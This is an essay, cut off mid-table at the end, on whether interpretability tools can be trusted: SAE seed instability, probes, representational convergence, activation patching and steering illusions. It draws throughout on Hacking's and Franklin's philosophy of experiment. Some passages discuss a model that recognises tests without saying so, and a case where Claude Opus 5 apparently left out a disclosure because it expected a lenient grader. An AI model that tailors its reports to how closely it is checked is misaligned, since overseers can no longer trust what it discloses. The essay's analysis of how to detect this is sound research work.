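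Using many probes does not remove the problem of shared error. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies ten probes to a network, looking for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. Four are mean-difference directions and six are trained classifiers. All ten are linear and come from the activations of one base model, and the researchers chose the layer for each using judge labels on that model's outputs. Errors in those labels could lead to the wrong layer for all ten, so positive results from all ten would be much weaker evidence than positive results from ten independent probes.

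### One tool, two random seeds

The least demanding test of agreement is to run the same tool twice. SAE training starts from random numbers determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on part of the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

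The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent with a partner in the other SAE so as to maximize the average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Each latent has one direction for reading the activation (a row of W) and one for rebuilding it (a column of D). A latent counted as shared if matching on each direction gave the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

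The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Even 30 per cent is far more overlap than chance would produce, because Pythia 160M's activations have 768 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions nearly always have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. Something the runs had in common must have produced the shared latents. But the runs were alike in nearly every respect, so we can't tell from the overlap whether the source was the network, the text or the training rule.

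The unshared latents are more informative because they show how much the seed matters. Many of them look meaningful. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and this label predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same latent.

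Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. A defender of SAEs can reply that a latent found in only one run may still be a real feature. Each dictionary can hold only so many latents, so two runs might find different parts of a longer list of real features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer another explanation. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in their random starting weights, and counted how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the others, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in 5 per cent or fewer. These figures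 are not comparable with the 30 per cent for Llama, because the network and dictionary were smaller and the matching rule used only one of a latent's two directions. The unstable latents also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Suppose one SAE has three latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has three along (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The directions within each set are at right angles, and the two sets span the same space. But no latent in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none would count as shared under a cutoff of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues produced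 the same effect with artificial data in which they packed 20 known features into a plane. SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real network arises this way.

In such a case, two SAEs find the same region but divide it into different parts, as if two microscopes both showed something in one corner of a cell but showed different dots there. Their agreement gives some support to a claim about the region, but none to a claim about a particular latent, such as one labelled "deception". *PhysSAE* (2026) describes a similar split in networks that solve equations from physics. Matched latents from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the results of locating causal effects were stable across networks trained from different seeds.

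The type of SAE also affects the overlap. A ReLU SAE is trained with a penalty on its activations, while a TopK SAE keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds, even when both types used equally few latents at a time. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, with a little over 60 latents active per token, 0.3 per cent of ReLU latents were unstable, compared with 9.8 per cent of TopK latents. But the ReLU SAE was less accurate, accounting for 83 per cent of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89 per cent for the TopK SAE. Song and colleagues, however, found TopK more consistent in the settings they chose. Differences in how many latents never activate may explain part of the conflict.

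That disagreement appears in *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), which is mainly about a case of agreement that proved nothing. Archetypal SAEs build their directions out of typical activations, and their inventors reported that separate runs gave very similar dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung found that the runs had started from identical dictionaries. When they gave the runs different random starts, the archetypal SAEs converged about half as fast as ordinary TopK SAEs. A shared starting point may also have affected research on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from its makers that every SAE in it started from the same seed, and they suspect this helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers.

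Developers can also improve agreement by legitimate means. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a change to the training procedure that makes both ReLU and TopK SAEs more consistent across seeds. But van Fraassen's point about tuning implies that if developers keep only the training methods that give consistent results across seeds, that consistency no longer tests those methods. They need a test they did not select for, such as whether the stable latents matter more to the network's predictions than the unstable ones.

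### Different tools on one network

Studies that compare tools often test which one performs best rather than whether they find the same thing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, compared probes that use SAE latents with other probes. In many settings where the SAE had seemed to help, the advantage disappeared against a stronger baseline.

Other groups had reported better results for SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that the studies differed in how they combined activations from different tokens, which latents they selected and what they compared the SAE with. One group's SAE probes combined evidence from several tokens, while the competing neural baseline used only the last token. The survey warns against attributing the whole conflict to this difference and calls for a study that holds the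 model, layer, data and tuning effort fixed.

Two equally accurate tools might still disagree about the network. Suppose that in a researcher's data, every French text gives the activation (3, 3) and every other text gives (0, 0). A probe that reads only the first entry and a probe that reads only the second both identify French perfectly, although their directions are at right angles. The researcher would notice the difference only if she compared the directions or found a text that the probes classify differently, such as one that gives (3, 0).

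*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) comes closer to comparing what the tools find. It tests two ways of picking out the neurons that carry a concept when several concepts are correlated in the texts. One picks the neurons with the largest mean difference in activation, and the other picks those with the largest weights in a trained probe. The probe method worked better when only a few neurons were kept, but the mean-difference method generally overtook it somewhere between five and ten. Since the two methods performed differently with the same number of neurons, they must have located the concept in different neurons, even though both used the same activations and labels.

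### Different networks

Some researchers look instead for agreement between networks. The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained networks learn the same features. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) think there is some evidence that SAEs trained on different models share concepts, but they say the finer details depend on the SAE's training text.

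In these comparisons, the networks are the specimens and the interpretability tool is the instrument. A biologist who sees the same structure in two bacteria under the same microscope can't tell from this whether the microscope or the fixative created it. Mesosomes, for example, appeared in many bacteria because chemical fixation produced them.

The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. To test this, researchers give pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then check whether the two models represent the same pairs of items as similar.

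In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two faults in the usual measurements of similarity between networks. First, some similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated networks, by an amount that grows with d/n, where d is the number of entries in an activation and n is the number of items. Larger networks have longer activations, so their scores rise with size whether or not the networks are similar. Second, researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to score high by chance.

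To correct both faults, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole procedure many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was measured by the overall pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured only by which items were nearest neighbours. More able language models agreed more with vision models about which items belonged together, but not about how far apart the items were.

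*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes which part of the convergence survives. It notes that the two measures differ in more than scale, since only one depends on distances. The paper therefore introduces a large-scale measure that ignores distances. This measure joins all the items into a single tree with the shortest total branch length, then counts how many branches two models have in common. More capable models agreed more on this measure too, so the convergence extends beyond close neighbours. When the distances also had to match, the trend flattened.

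Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of 1,024 items, a vision model and a language model shared on average 1.35 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. With 15 million items, they shared only 0.08. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept their agreement as the collection grew.

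A small collection forces agreement because it offers few alternatives. If it contains only one other car, both models will pick that car. In a large collection, the vision model can pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Captions usually leave out the angle, but richer captions did not close the gap. So far the evidence for agreement between vision and language models is strongest for coarse comparisons, whereas Skaer's pictures agreed in detail.

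### Shared networks or shared training data

Some of the agreement may arise because the networks learned from the same data. Many large language models have trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web, and on Wikipedia. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested this by training pairs of small networks and controlling how much their training had in common. They varied the proportion of training examples that some pairs shared, and gave other pairs the same images but changed the task. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit, so one network might learn to name the shape while the other learned to name the digit.

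Networks were more similar when they shared examples or a task, and most similar when they shared both. In the experiment on tasks, the two networks saw exactly the same images, so the data could not explain the difference in similarity. These were small image classifiers and language models, and the results do not show how much of the similarity between two commercial chatbots comes from shared text.

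If two networks learned a feature for French from the same web pages, a tool that finds it in both is correct, though a network trained on other text might not have the feature. Shared texts can also cause errors in the SAEs themselves. If a researcher trains SAEs for two networks on the same texts, those texts may lead both SAEs to merge the same pair of features into one false latent. She can separate these possibilities by changing one set of training data at a time. If a latent disappears when she changes only the SAE's texts, its presence depends on those texts. If it disappears when she changes only the network's training data, it probably reflected something the first network had learned.

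### A closer counterpart to unrelated physics

Interpretability researchers can find more independent evidence by using readings that depend on different materials. Four are available in principle:

| Reading | How the researcher gets it | What could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Works out from the network's fixed numbers what a component would do, without running any text | The component may never be active in normal use |
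| Activations | Runs texts and applies a probe or an SAE | The texts may contain a confound, or the network may not use the information |
| Behaviour | Changes the prompt and observes the output | Another mechanism may produce the same output |
| Training data | Looks for the examples that taught the network the behaviour, ideally retraining without them | Similar examples may have had no effect |

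The first two readings are connected, because weights determine activations. Their mistakes can still be unrelated, because a badly chosen set of texts cannot distort a reading of the weights, which uses no texts. This holds only if the researcher finds the direction in the weights without using the activations. If she takes an SAE latent and checks which words its direction favours in the network's output layer, she is testing a direction that the SAE learned from activations. The same researcher also interprets all four readings, and she may describe each result with the concept she hoped to find.

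*Case Study*, a web page assessing the validity of SAE features, sets out part of this programme as a grid. Its rows and columns are two SAE seeds, a probe and an analysis of weights, and each cell should record how well two of them agree. Only the cell for the two seeds is filled in, with "low-moderate". The page says that no comparisons across methods exist. That is too strong if comparisons of accuracy count, but filling the empty cells would take evidence that the methods converge on the same structure, which equal accuracy does not show.

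Only one tool suggested that Claude Opus 5 expected a lenient grader during its expense audit, and a fuller comparison would test this in other ways. In a behavioural test, researchers could tell the model that a strict auditor would check every line, and see whether it included the missing note about the overlap more often than after an equally long instruction about something else. They could also use a probe for grading, trained on unrelated tasks, to detect the idea in the activations without producing any English. Someone with access to the training records could check whether the model had encountered graders that overlooked such omissions, and someone with the weights could test whether components that respond to grading affect how much the model discloses. Each method could fail while the others succeeded, so agreement among them would be informative. Anthropic has not published the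 model's weights or training data, so outsiders can run only the behavioural test.

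## Interfering with the object, in cells and in networks

Anthropic's researchers could test the lenient grader more directly than outsiders can. They could suppress whatever in the activations seems to represent it, run the audit again, and see whether the missing note returns. A biologist does something similar when she pokes a structure in a cell to find out whether it is there. Hacking drew two conclusions from such interference, and they need different arguments. He held that an image can be believed when the experimenter acts on the specimen and sees the expected change. He also held that electrons, which nobody can see, are real because physicists use them as tools.

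### The needle and the plunger

In *Microscopes*, Hacking describes injecting fluid into a cell. A tiny glass needle jerks through the cell wall. As he gently turns a screw on a plunger big enough to handle, a fatty liquid oozes from the needle's tip in the image. He then bursts the cell and has to start again with another.

The timing gives this evidence most of its value. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin every minute for twenty minutes and turns the screw only after heads, and the droplet grows after every head and never after tails. A droplet that grew or stayed still at random would match the coin with a probability of about one in a million. Because the coin tosses determine when she turns the screw, nothing already going on in the cell or the lens can explain the match. Two microscopes can show the same artifact in a badly fixed cell, but there is no reason to expect that artifact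 to change with the coin tosses.

The experiment mainly supports belief in the things it touches. It shows that there is a barrier where the cell wall appears in the image, but it gives much less reason to believe that a speck elsewhere in the image is real.

Interfering with an object can also create the thing it is supposed to test. When biologists stain a cell, for example, the dye may reveal damage that it caused. They can sometimes check for this by looking at the cell without dye. Hacking's example is the polarising microscope, which shows the transparent fibres of striated muscle without any stain because the fibres change the polarisation of the light passing through them.

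Hacking also thinks that people learn to see through a microscope by working with their hands. Someone who has only looked may mistake a speck of dust for part of a fly, and learns to tell them apart by dissecting flies under the microscope.

### Electrons as tools

Experimenters can't inject anything into an electron, so Hacking needs a different argument that electrons are real. He says he was convinced by an experiment at Stanford that looked for electric charges smaller than the electron's. The physicists adjusted the charge on a small superconducting metal sphere by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real", and philosophers call this position entity realism.

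He develops it in *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983), the last chapter of *Representing and Intervening*. The main example is PEGGY II, a device that supplied a particle accelerator with polarised electrons, most of which spin the same way. Polarised laser light knocked the electrons out of a crystal of gallium arsenide, and reversing the light's polarisation reversed their spin. Charles Prescott and colleagues fired these electrons at a target and found that electrons with one direction of spin scattered very slightly more often than electrons with the other. The result showed that, in an interaction called the weak neutral current, a process and its mirror image can occur at different rates.

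The builders of PEGGY II used electrons to investigate something else, not to test whether electrons exist. They relied on what Hacking calls home truths, which are simple, well-tested facts such as the electron's mass, charge and spin. Hacking thinks that once electrons are used this way, they are no longer hypothetical. He does not extend the same confidence to whole theories, or to things that physicists had detected but could not yet use. In the 1980s he left out neutrinos, bosons and black holes.

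Explaining why using something should prove that it exists is harder than it looks. Miller (2016), in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, finds five possible arguments in Hacking's text. He names one after Giambattista Vico, an Italian philosopher who held that people truly know only what they make.

| Reading | Why the use of electrons supports their existence | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
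| No miracles | The physicists' success would be a miracle if electrons did not exist | It convinces nobody who refuses to infer truth from a good explanation |
| Indispensability | Physicists can't help treating electrons as real while using them, and beliefs should match actions | It needs a further reason why everyone else should defer to physicists |
| Transcendental | The experiments would be impossible without electrons | Physicists used quarks to study another property, charm, before they were convinced that quarks exist |
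| Vichian | People know the causes of what they can reliably produce | Scientists sometimes produce an effect without fully understanding its causes |
| No argument | Watching the laboratory at work shows that electrons are real | Electrons are much less evident than a physicist's hands |

Hacking denies that he infers the existence of electrons from the success of the experiments, because the builders already assumed that electrons exist. Miller still considers the no-miracles reading viable, since Hacking may be arguing from the success of experimental practice in general. This reading is also the most useful for judging an instrument, because the researcher can then ask in each case what else could have produced the success.

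### Holes, magnons and phlogiston

*Manipulative success and the unreal* (Gelfert, 2003) describes how John Bardeen and Walter Brattain discovered the transistor effect in 1947 while trying to control a current through a semiconductor. One of their contacts was accidentally in the wrong place, and the device amplified the current, but only when they reversed the voltage. It behaved as though the contact had injected positively charged particles.

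Yet only electrons move freely in such a crystal. Bardeen and Brattain had injected holes, which are places where an electron is missing. A hole acts as a positive charge because no electron is there to balance the crystal's positive ions. It moves like an empty seat in a row where people keep shifting over by one. Physicists call holes quasi-particles, and there are many other kinds. One is the magnon, a disturbance shared by all N electron spins in a magnet whose spins all point the same way. Each spin tilts a little and loses 1/N of a unit, so the total loss is the same as if one spin had flipped.

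Experimenters inject quasi-particles from one material into another, measure their spectra and build amplifiers with them. Hacking wrote that the decisive evidence for electron spin came when physicists could polarise electrons and make them scatter differently. Gelfert replies that physicists can give quasi-particles a spin too, so quasi-particles pass Hacking's test. But one of Hacking's home truths is that a solid contains only atoms and electrons. No particular set of electrons makes up a given magnon, and the same 10²³ or so electrons can support magnons and other quasi-particles at once. Explaining quasi-particles away as collective effects takes much theory, which Hacking wanted to do without.

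One defence of Hacking, which Gelfert credits to the philosopher Robert Nola, is that nobody can manipulate what does not exist. That is true, but the experimenter still needs to know what she manipulated, and she cannot learn that from her success. Brigitte Falkenburg, a philosopher of physics, defends the reality of the quasi-particles. In a passage quoted in a physicist's blog post, *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010), she compares them to share prices. A share price depends on the collective behaviour of investors, but people accept that it exists, since they can push it up or down by trading and its fall can wreck an economy.

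Gelfert replied in a comment under the post that quasi-particles are certainly real enough to manipulate, but that manipulation alone cannot show what kind of thing they are. He thinks the share price helps his case, since it is nothing more than what traders are willing to pay. By this point the two sides hardly disagree about the physics. Both accept that the experimenter is manipulating a real cause and needs theory to find out whether it is one thing or the joint effect of many.

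Phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials gave off, is a harder case for entity realism. Some recent versions of entity realism require that a thing be observable, countable and present in several sciences as well as manipulable. Phlogiston did not exist, but the chemists' manipulations worked, and *Making the unreal real* (2025) draws on their writings to argue that phlogiston met these conditions.

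### Patching, ablation and steering

Like Bardeen and Brattain, researchers who change a network's behaviour have certainly altered something, but they have to work out what. They mainly use three kinds of intervention.

The first is activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another, as in the example of the two capitals. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a researcher can patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If a is the component's activation in the first run, b its activation in the second and v a direction of length one, the patched activation in the second run is

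b′ = b + (v·a − v·b) v.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to a network. The researcher replaces the component's activation with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measures how much worse the network performs. The average is often safer, because an all-zero activation may never occur in normal use and can disturb later layers for that reason alone.

To steer a network, the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction while the network runs:

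x′ = x + αv.

α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the direction. She may take v from a probe, a difference of averages or an SAE. With an SAE she can also clamp a latent, which means holding its activation at a fixed value regardless of the text.

She must judge the result by the network's output, not by the tool that supplied the direction. The toy probe for French introduced earlier had weights w = (2, 1) and bias −4, and it gave the activation (3, 0.4) a probability of 92 per cent. Subtracting half of w from the activation leaves (2, −0.1) and lowers the probability to about 48 per cent. Subtracting any positive multiple of w lowers the probe's score, w·x + b, even if the network goes on writing French as before.

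A well-known demonstration of steering passes this check. In 2024 Anthropic trained an SAE on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent that was most active on text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers clamped the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and claimed to be the bridge. The effect was visible without the SAE, so the label evidently fits what the direction does at that strength. Its effect at ordinary strength is less certain, just as a cell soaked in ten times the usual amount of dye is a poor guide to a healthy one.

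### The indirect-object circuit and self-repair

Researchers have combined many small interventions to explain how a network performs a whole task. The classic case is a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object.

The circuit contains 26 attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. Some heads detect that John occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from John. The last group, the name movers, then copies the remaining name into the output. This explanation goes beyond listing the important parts because it predicts what should happen when someone interferes at each step.

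When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the model mostly kept its preference for Mary, contrary to prediction. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, began copying the name. Researchers call this self-repair. As Makelov and colleagues report, McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that self-repair can make an important component look unimportant.

Suppose a main head adds 4 points to the score for "Mary", and a backup head adds nothing while the main head works but 3 points when it is missing. Ablating the main head alone lowers the score by only 1, ablating the backup alone doesn't change it, and ablating both lowers it by 4. A researcher who tested the heads one at a time and added up the results would find a quarter of the effect and might conclude that other parts of the network produce the rest.

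Therefore, if ablating a component changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the component does nothing. If someone suppressed the idea of a lenient grader in the expense audit and the note was still missing, they could not yet conclude that the idea had played no part.

### An effect through a coordinate that never varied

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction.

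Suppose a component's activation has two entries, (d, m). The rest of the network uses only m, and the output equals m. The activation is (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B. So d differs between the inputs but affects nothing, while m could affect the output but is 0 both times. Makelov and colleagues would call d a disconnected direction and m a dormant one.

Patching the whole activation from A into B turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0). The output stays at 0, which correctly suggests that this component does not pass the difference between A and B on to the output. Now patch only along v = (1, 1)/√2. A has the value 1/√2 along v and B has −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Adding √2 times v, which is (1, 1), to B's activation gives

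(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The output rises from 0 to 1 because the disconnected half of v detects the difference between the inputs, and the dormant half turns it into an effect that the component never has on either input. A researcher who saw only the rise would wrongly conclude that v carries the difference.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a desired way. In a layer that contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit, they found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching along it cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, but patching the entire layer increased that preference by about 8 per cent.

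Elsewhere in the same network, they found a direction that carried the order of the names and held up under further tests of how the network uses it, so they do not conclude that patching directions is useless. But they think the illusion is common, and they use it to explain a puzzling result about editing facts. Researchers can change a model's answer about, say, where a landmark is by making a small change to one layer's weights. Hase and colleagues had found that such edits work whether or not the layer appears to store the fact, which would be explained if the edits open a dormant pathway.

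Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, argued in a 2024 reply that even good explanations count as illusions under this definition. They also argued that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The toy example shows why the definition is open to dispute. We can also describe the same activations by u = (d + m)/√2 and w = (d − m)/√2. Both coordinates then differ between A and B, and both affect the output, but their effects cancel. Neither is disconnected or dormant, and v is the direction of u. Makelov and colleagues mention this description but find it hard to believe of real networks, because almost every layer of the relevant type between two communicating components would have to contain a pair of directions that cancel each other.

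More patching of this component cannot show which description is correct, since both predict the same output for every possible patch. A researcher would have to look at how earlier layers produce the activation. If those layers compute u and w separately, the cancellation is part of how the network works.

### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of a learned direction with that of patching the whole activation at the same place. This check works whichever description is right. The patch involves no training, so its effect cannot come from a training objective.

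They prove that when a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the toy example, the direction perpendicular to v is (1, −1)/√2. Patching along it gives (0, −1), so the output falls from 0 to −1. The effects of patching along the two directions, +1 and −1, add up to 0, the effect of the whole patch. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, and training that selects for a large effect can find such a part.

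Published results contain many parts of this kind. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in networks, the typical DAS score is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Researchers had taken such scores as a sign that DAS isolates concepts especially well. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's own examples, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, judges a film review. Patching the model's whole last internal state moves its answer exactly as far as replacing the whole review does, because the output depends only on that state. Patching one direction of that state, found by DAS, moves the answer three times as far.

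The usual way of training DAS encourages this. Suppose the network's log odds for the desired answer are −2 on one input and +2 on the other, a difference of 4. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which with two possible answers is −ln p, where p is the probability of the desired one. This loss is about 0.13 at log odds of +2 and about 0.002 at +6. Training therefore favours a direction that raises the log odds by 8, twice the difference between the inputs, over one that raises them by 4. A squared error with the natural change of 4 as its target would be 0 for a change of 4 and 16 for a change of 8.

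When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective in this way, most of the excess disappeared, and at the last internal state this held across fourteen models. With the usual objective, DAS also produced effects at places in the networks where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. It did so mostly by changing what attention heads attended to. A researcher mapping where a network handles a concept would have wrongly marked those places.

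Their check can expose an inflated effect, but passing it does not prove that a direction is one the network itself uses. A researcher could train a bad direction so that its effect shrinks to the right size. The whole patch is also an imperfect reference in the middle of a network, where the output still depends on unpatched tokens.

### Several circuits, and maps that do the work

A direction or circuit that passes all these tests may still be one of several that would. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that more than one algorithm could match a network under intervention.

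Redundancy is one way this can happen. A network might have two units that both copy its input, and an output that is on if either unit is on. Either unit alone reproduces everything the network does, so each makes a faithful circuit without unnecessary parts, but neither is the only such circuit. An engineer who disabled one unit to stop an unwanted behaviour would find that the behaviour continued.

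Causal abstraction is a stricter standard than reproducing behaviour. It compares a network with an algorithm, such as "find the name that occurs once and print it" for the indirect-object task. The researcher looks for a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. She then changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether both give the same answer. If they always do, she has evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

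Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that this standard is almost trivial to meet if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because under fairly mild assumptions such a map can match any network to any algorithm. In their tests, maps scored perfectly on the indirect-object task even when the language models had random weights and could not do the task.

A map can do this if every prompt produces a different activation, because the activation then identifies the prompt. The map can compute the answer the algorithm requires for that prompt and output an activation that makes the network print it, so the map solves the task and the network only prints the result. Sutter and colleagues themselves suggest, in a passage that Tanyel and Ayvaz quote, that even a linear map may "learn the task".

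Researchers can limit the problem by allowing only simple maps, as DAS does by using straight directions. But they then assume that the network stores its variables along straight directions, which is one of the things they wanted to find out.

### Where the needle comes from

In some ways an interpretability researcher has better control over a network than Hacking had over his cell. She can set any number in the network to any value, repeat a run with everything else unchanged, and never has to replace a burst specimen. But Hacking could follow his needle from his hand to its tip, and he knew where it was and what it contained without relying on his beliefs about the cell. This knowledge was not fully independent of the microscope, because he says that people make these needles under one. Still, the plunger and screw are ordinary objects, and he could turn the screw without looking.

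A steering direction usually comes from the instrument being tested. An SAE supplies both the direction and the texts that somebody uses to label it, and the researcher then steers along the direction to check the label. If increasing a latent labelled "deception" makes the model lie more, anyone can read the lies in the output, so this is real evidence that adding the vector causes lying. It doesn't establish that the network used the same direction when it lied on its own, and the toy example shows that the first can be true without the second.

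The prompt is the closest equivalent to the plunger. A researcher can see and change the text without a probe or an SAE, and record how the output changes. She then repeats the run with the changed prompt while holding the suspected direction at its value from the original run. If the direction carries the effect, much of the change in the output should disappear. In the toy example, the output is 0 for both A and B, so there is no change to remove. Holding v at its original value changes the output to −1, so the intervention produces an effect instead of blocking one.

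For Claude Opus 5's expense audit, Anthropic could build on the behavioural test with the strict auditor. If the model adds the missing note only when the prompt announces the auditor, researchers could set the direction that seems to represent a lenient grader in the original run to its value from the auditor run, and see whether the note appears. They should also patch all of the layer's activations from the auditor run into the original run. If changing the single direction produces the note but patching the whole layer does not, they have probably activated a pathway that the model was not using. If neither produces the note, they would have to check other layers and look for backup components before rejecting the grader as an explanation.

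## Franklin's strategies and the dispute over calibration

Hacking's two grounds for trusting an instrument do not always apply. An astronomer cannot change something in a distant galaxy to see whether its image changes too, and if only a radio telescope can detect the galaxy, she has no unrelated instrument to check the telescope against. Allan Franklin looked for grounds that would help in such cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Slobodan Perovic list seven further strategies that scientists have used.

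### Seven more ways to defend a reading

Calibration is the first strategy on Franklin's list. Glowing hydrogen gives off visible light at a few fixed wavelengths in the Balmer series, including about 656, 486 and 434 nanometres. If a new spectrometer shows lines in those places, it is probably working, and a chemist has more reason to believe the lines it shows for an unknown substance. If the lines are missing or out of place, she has reason to doubt all its readings. Passing the test is evidence only for similar conditions. A spectrometer that measures visible light correctly may still give wrong readings in the infrared.

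A scientist can also check that an instrument reproduces an artifact she knows will be there. In the 1940s, chemists measuring the infrared spectra of organic molecules could not always prepare a pure sample, so they sometimes put the substance in an oil paste. The known spectrum of the oil should then appear on top of the spectrum of the substance. This check has an advantage over checking the Balmer series, because the known and unknown lines come from the same run and the instrument can't have changed between measurements.

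Franklin names another strategy after Sherlock Holmes, who eliminated every explanation but one. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings argued that faulty data transmission, lightning, dust and interactions with Saturn's surroundings could not have produced the signals. Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 both recorded the signals, but the spacecraft were nearly identical, so their agreement did little to rule out a fault in the shared design. The strategy also can't eliminate an explanation that nobody has thought of.

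Sometimes the results themselves are too orderly to be an artifact. Galileo's early telescope might well have produced false spots of light near Jupiter, but it is hard to see how it could have produced spots that went into eclipse like moons. The spots also obey Kepler's third law, which says that the cube of an orbit's radius is proportional to the square of the time it takes. Europa's orbit is 1.59 times as wide as Io's and takes 2.01 times as long, and 1.59³ and 2.01² are both about 4.0. (Kepler published the law in 1619, nine years after Galileo announced the moons, so Galileo could not use this argument at first.)

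Robert Millikan argued in the same way when he measured the charge on tiny drops of oil. He reported between one and two thousand changes of charge, and every one was a single fixed amount or a small multiple of it. A faulty apparatus would more likely have produced a spread of values. The argument is weaker if the experimenter leaves out readings. Boyd notes in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021) that scholars have questioned why Millikan omitted some of his data.

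Two of the strategies rely on theory. In one, a well-supported theory of the phenomenon can back up a result, as it did when two experiments found the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. Theory predicted a mass of 82 ± 2.4 GeV/c², and the experiments measured 81 ± 5 and 80 (+10/−6) GeV/c². Other events could have looked like the particle, but they were unlikely to do so at the predicted mass. However, experimenters who know the expected answer may look for errors until they get it and then stop. Franklin's longer list of strategies in *The Replication Problem* (2019) includes a safeguard called blind analysis, in which physicists fix the rules for selecting data before they know the final result.

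A well-supported theory of the instrument also helps, as with the radio telescope, but it can't establish whether a particular apparatus is working properly. The OPERA experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light until physicists found a disconnected cable.

### A thousand bins

The last strategy is statistical argument. In the 1960s, physicists searched for new particles by sorting collisions into bins according to the combined mass of the particles that came out, then looking for a bump above a smooth background. At first, a bump usually counted as a new particle if it rose three standard deviations above the background. A standard deviation measures the typical size of chance fluctuations, and a single bin strays by three of them only 0.27 per cent of the time. But physicists were plotting so many graphs each year that some bins were bound to stray that far by chance,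 so they raised the threshold to four.

| Threshold in standard deviations | Chance per bin | Expected number in 1,000 bins | Chance of at least one |
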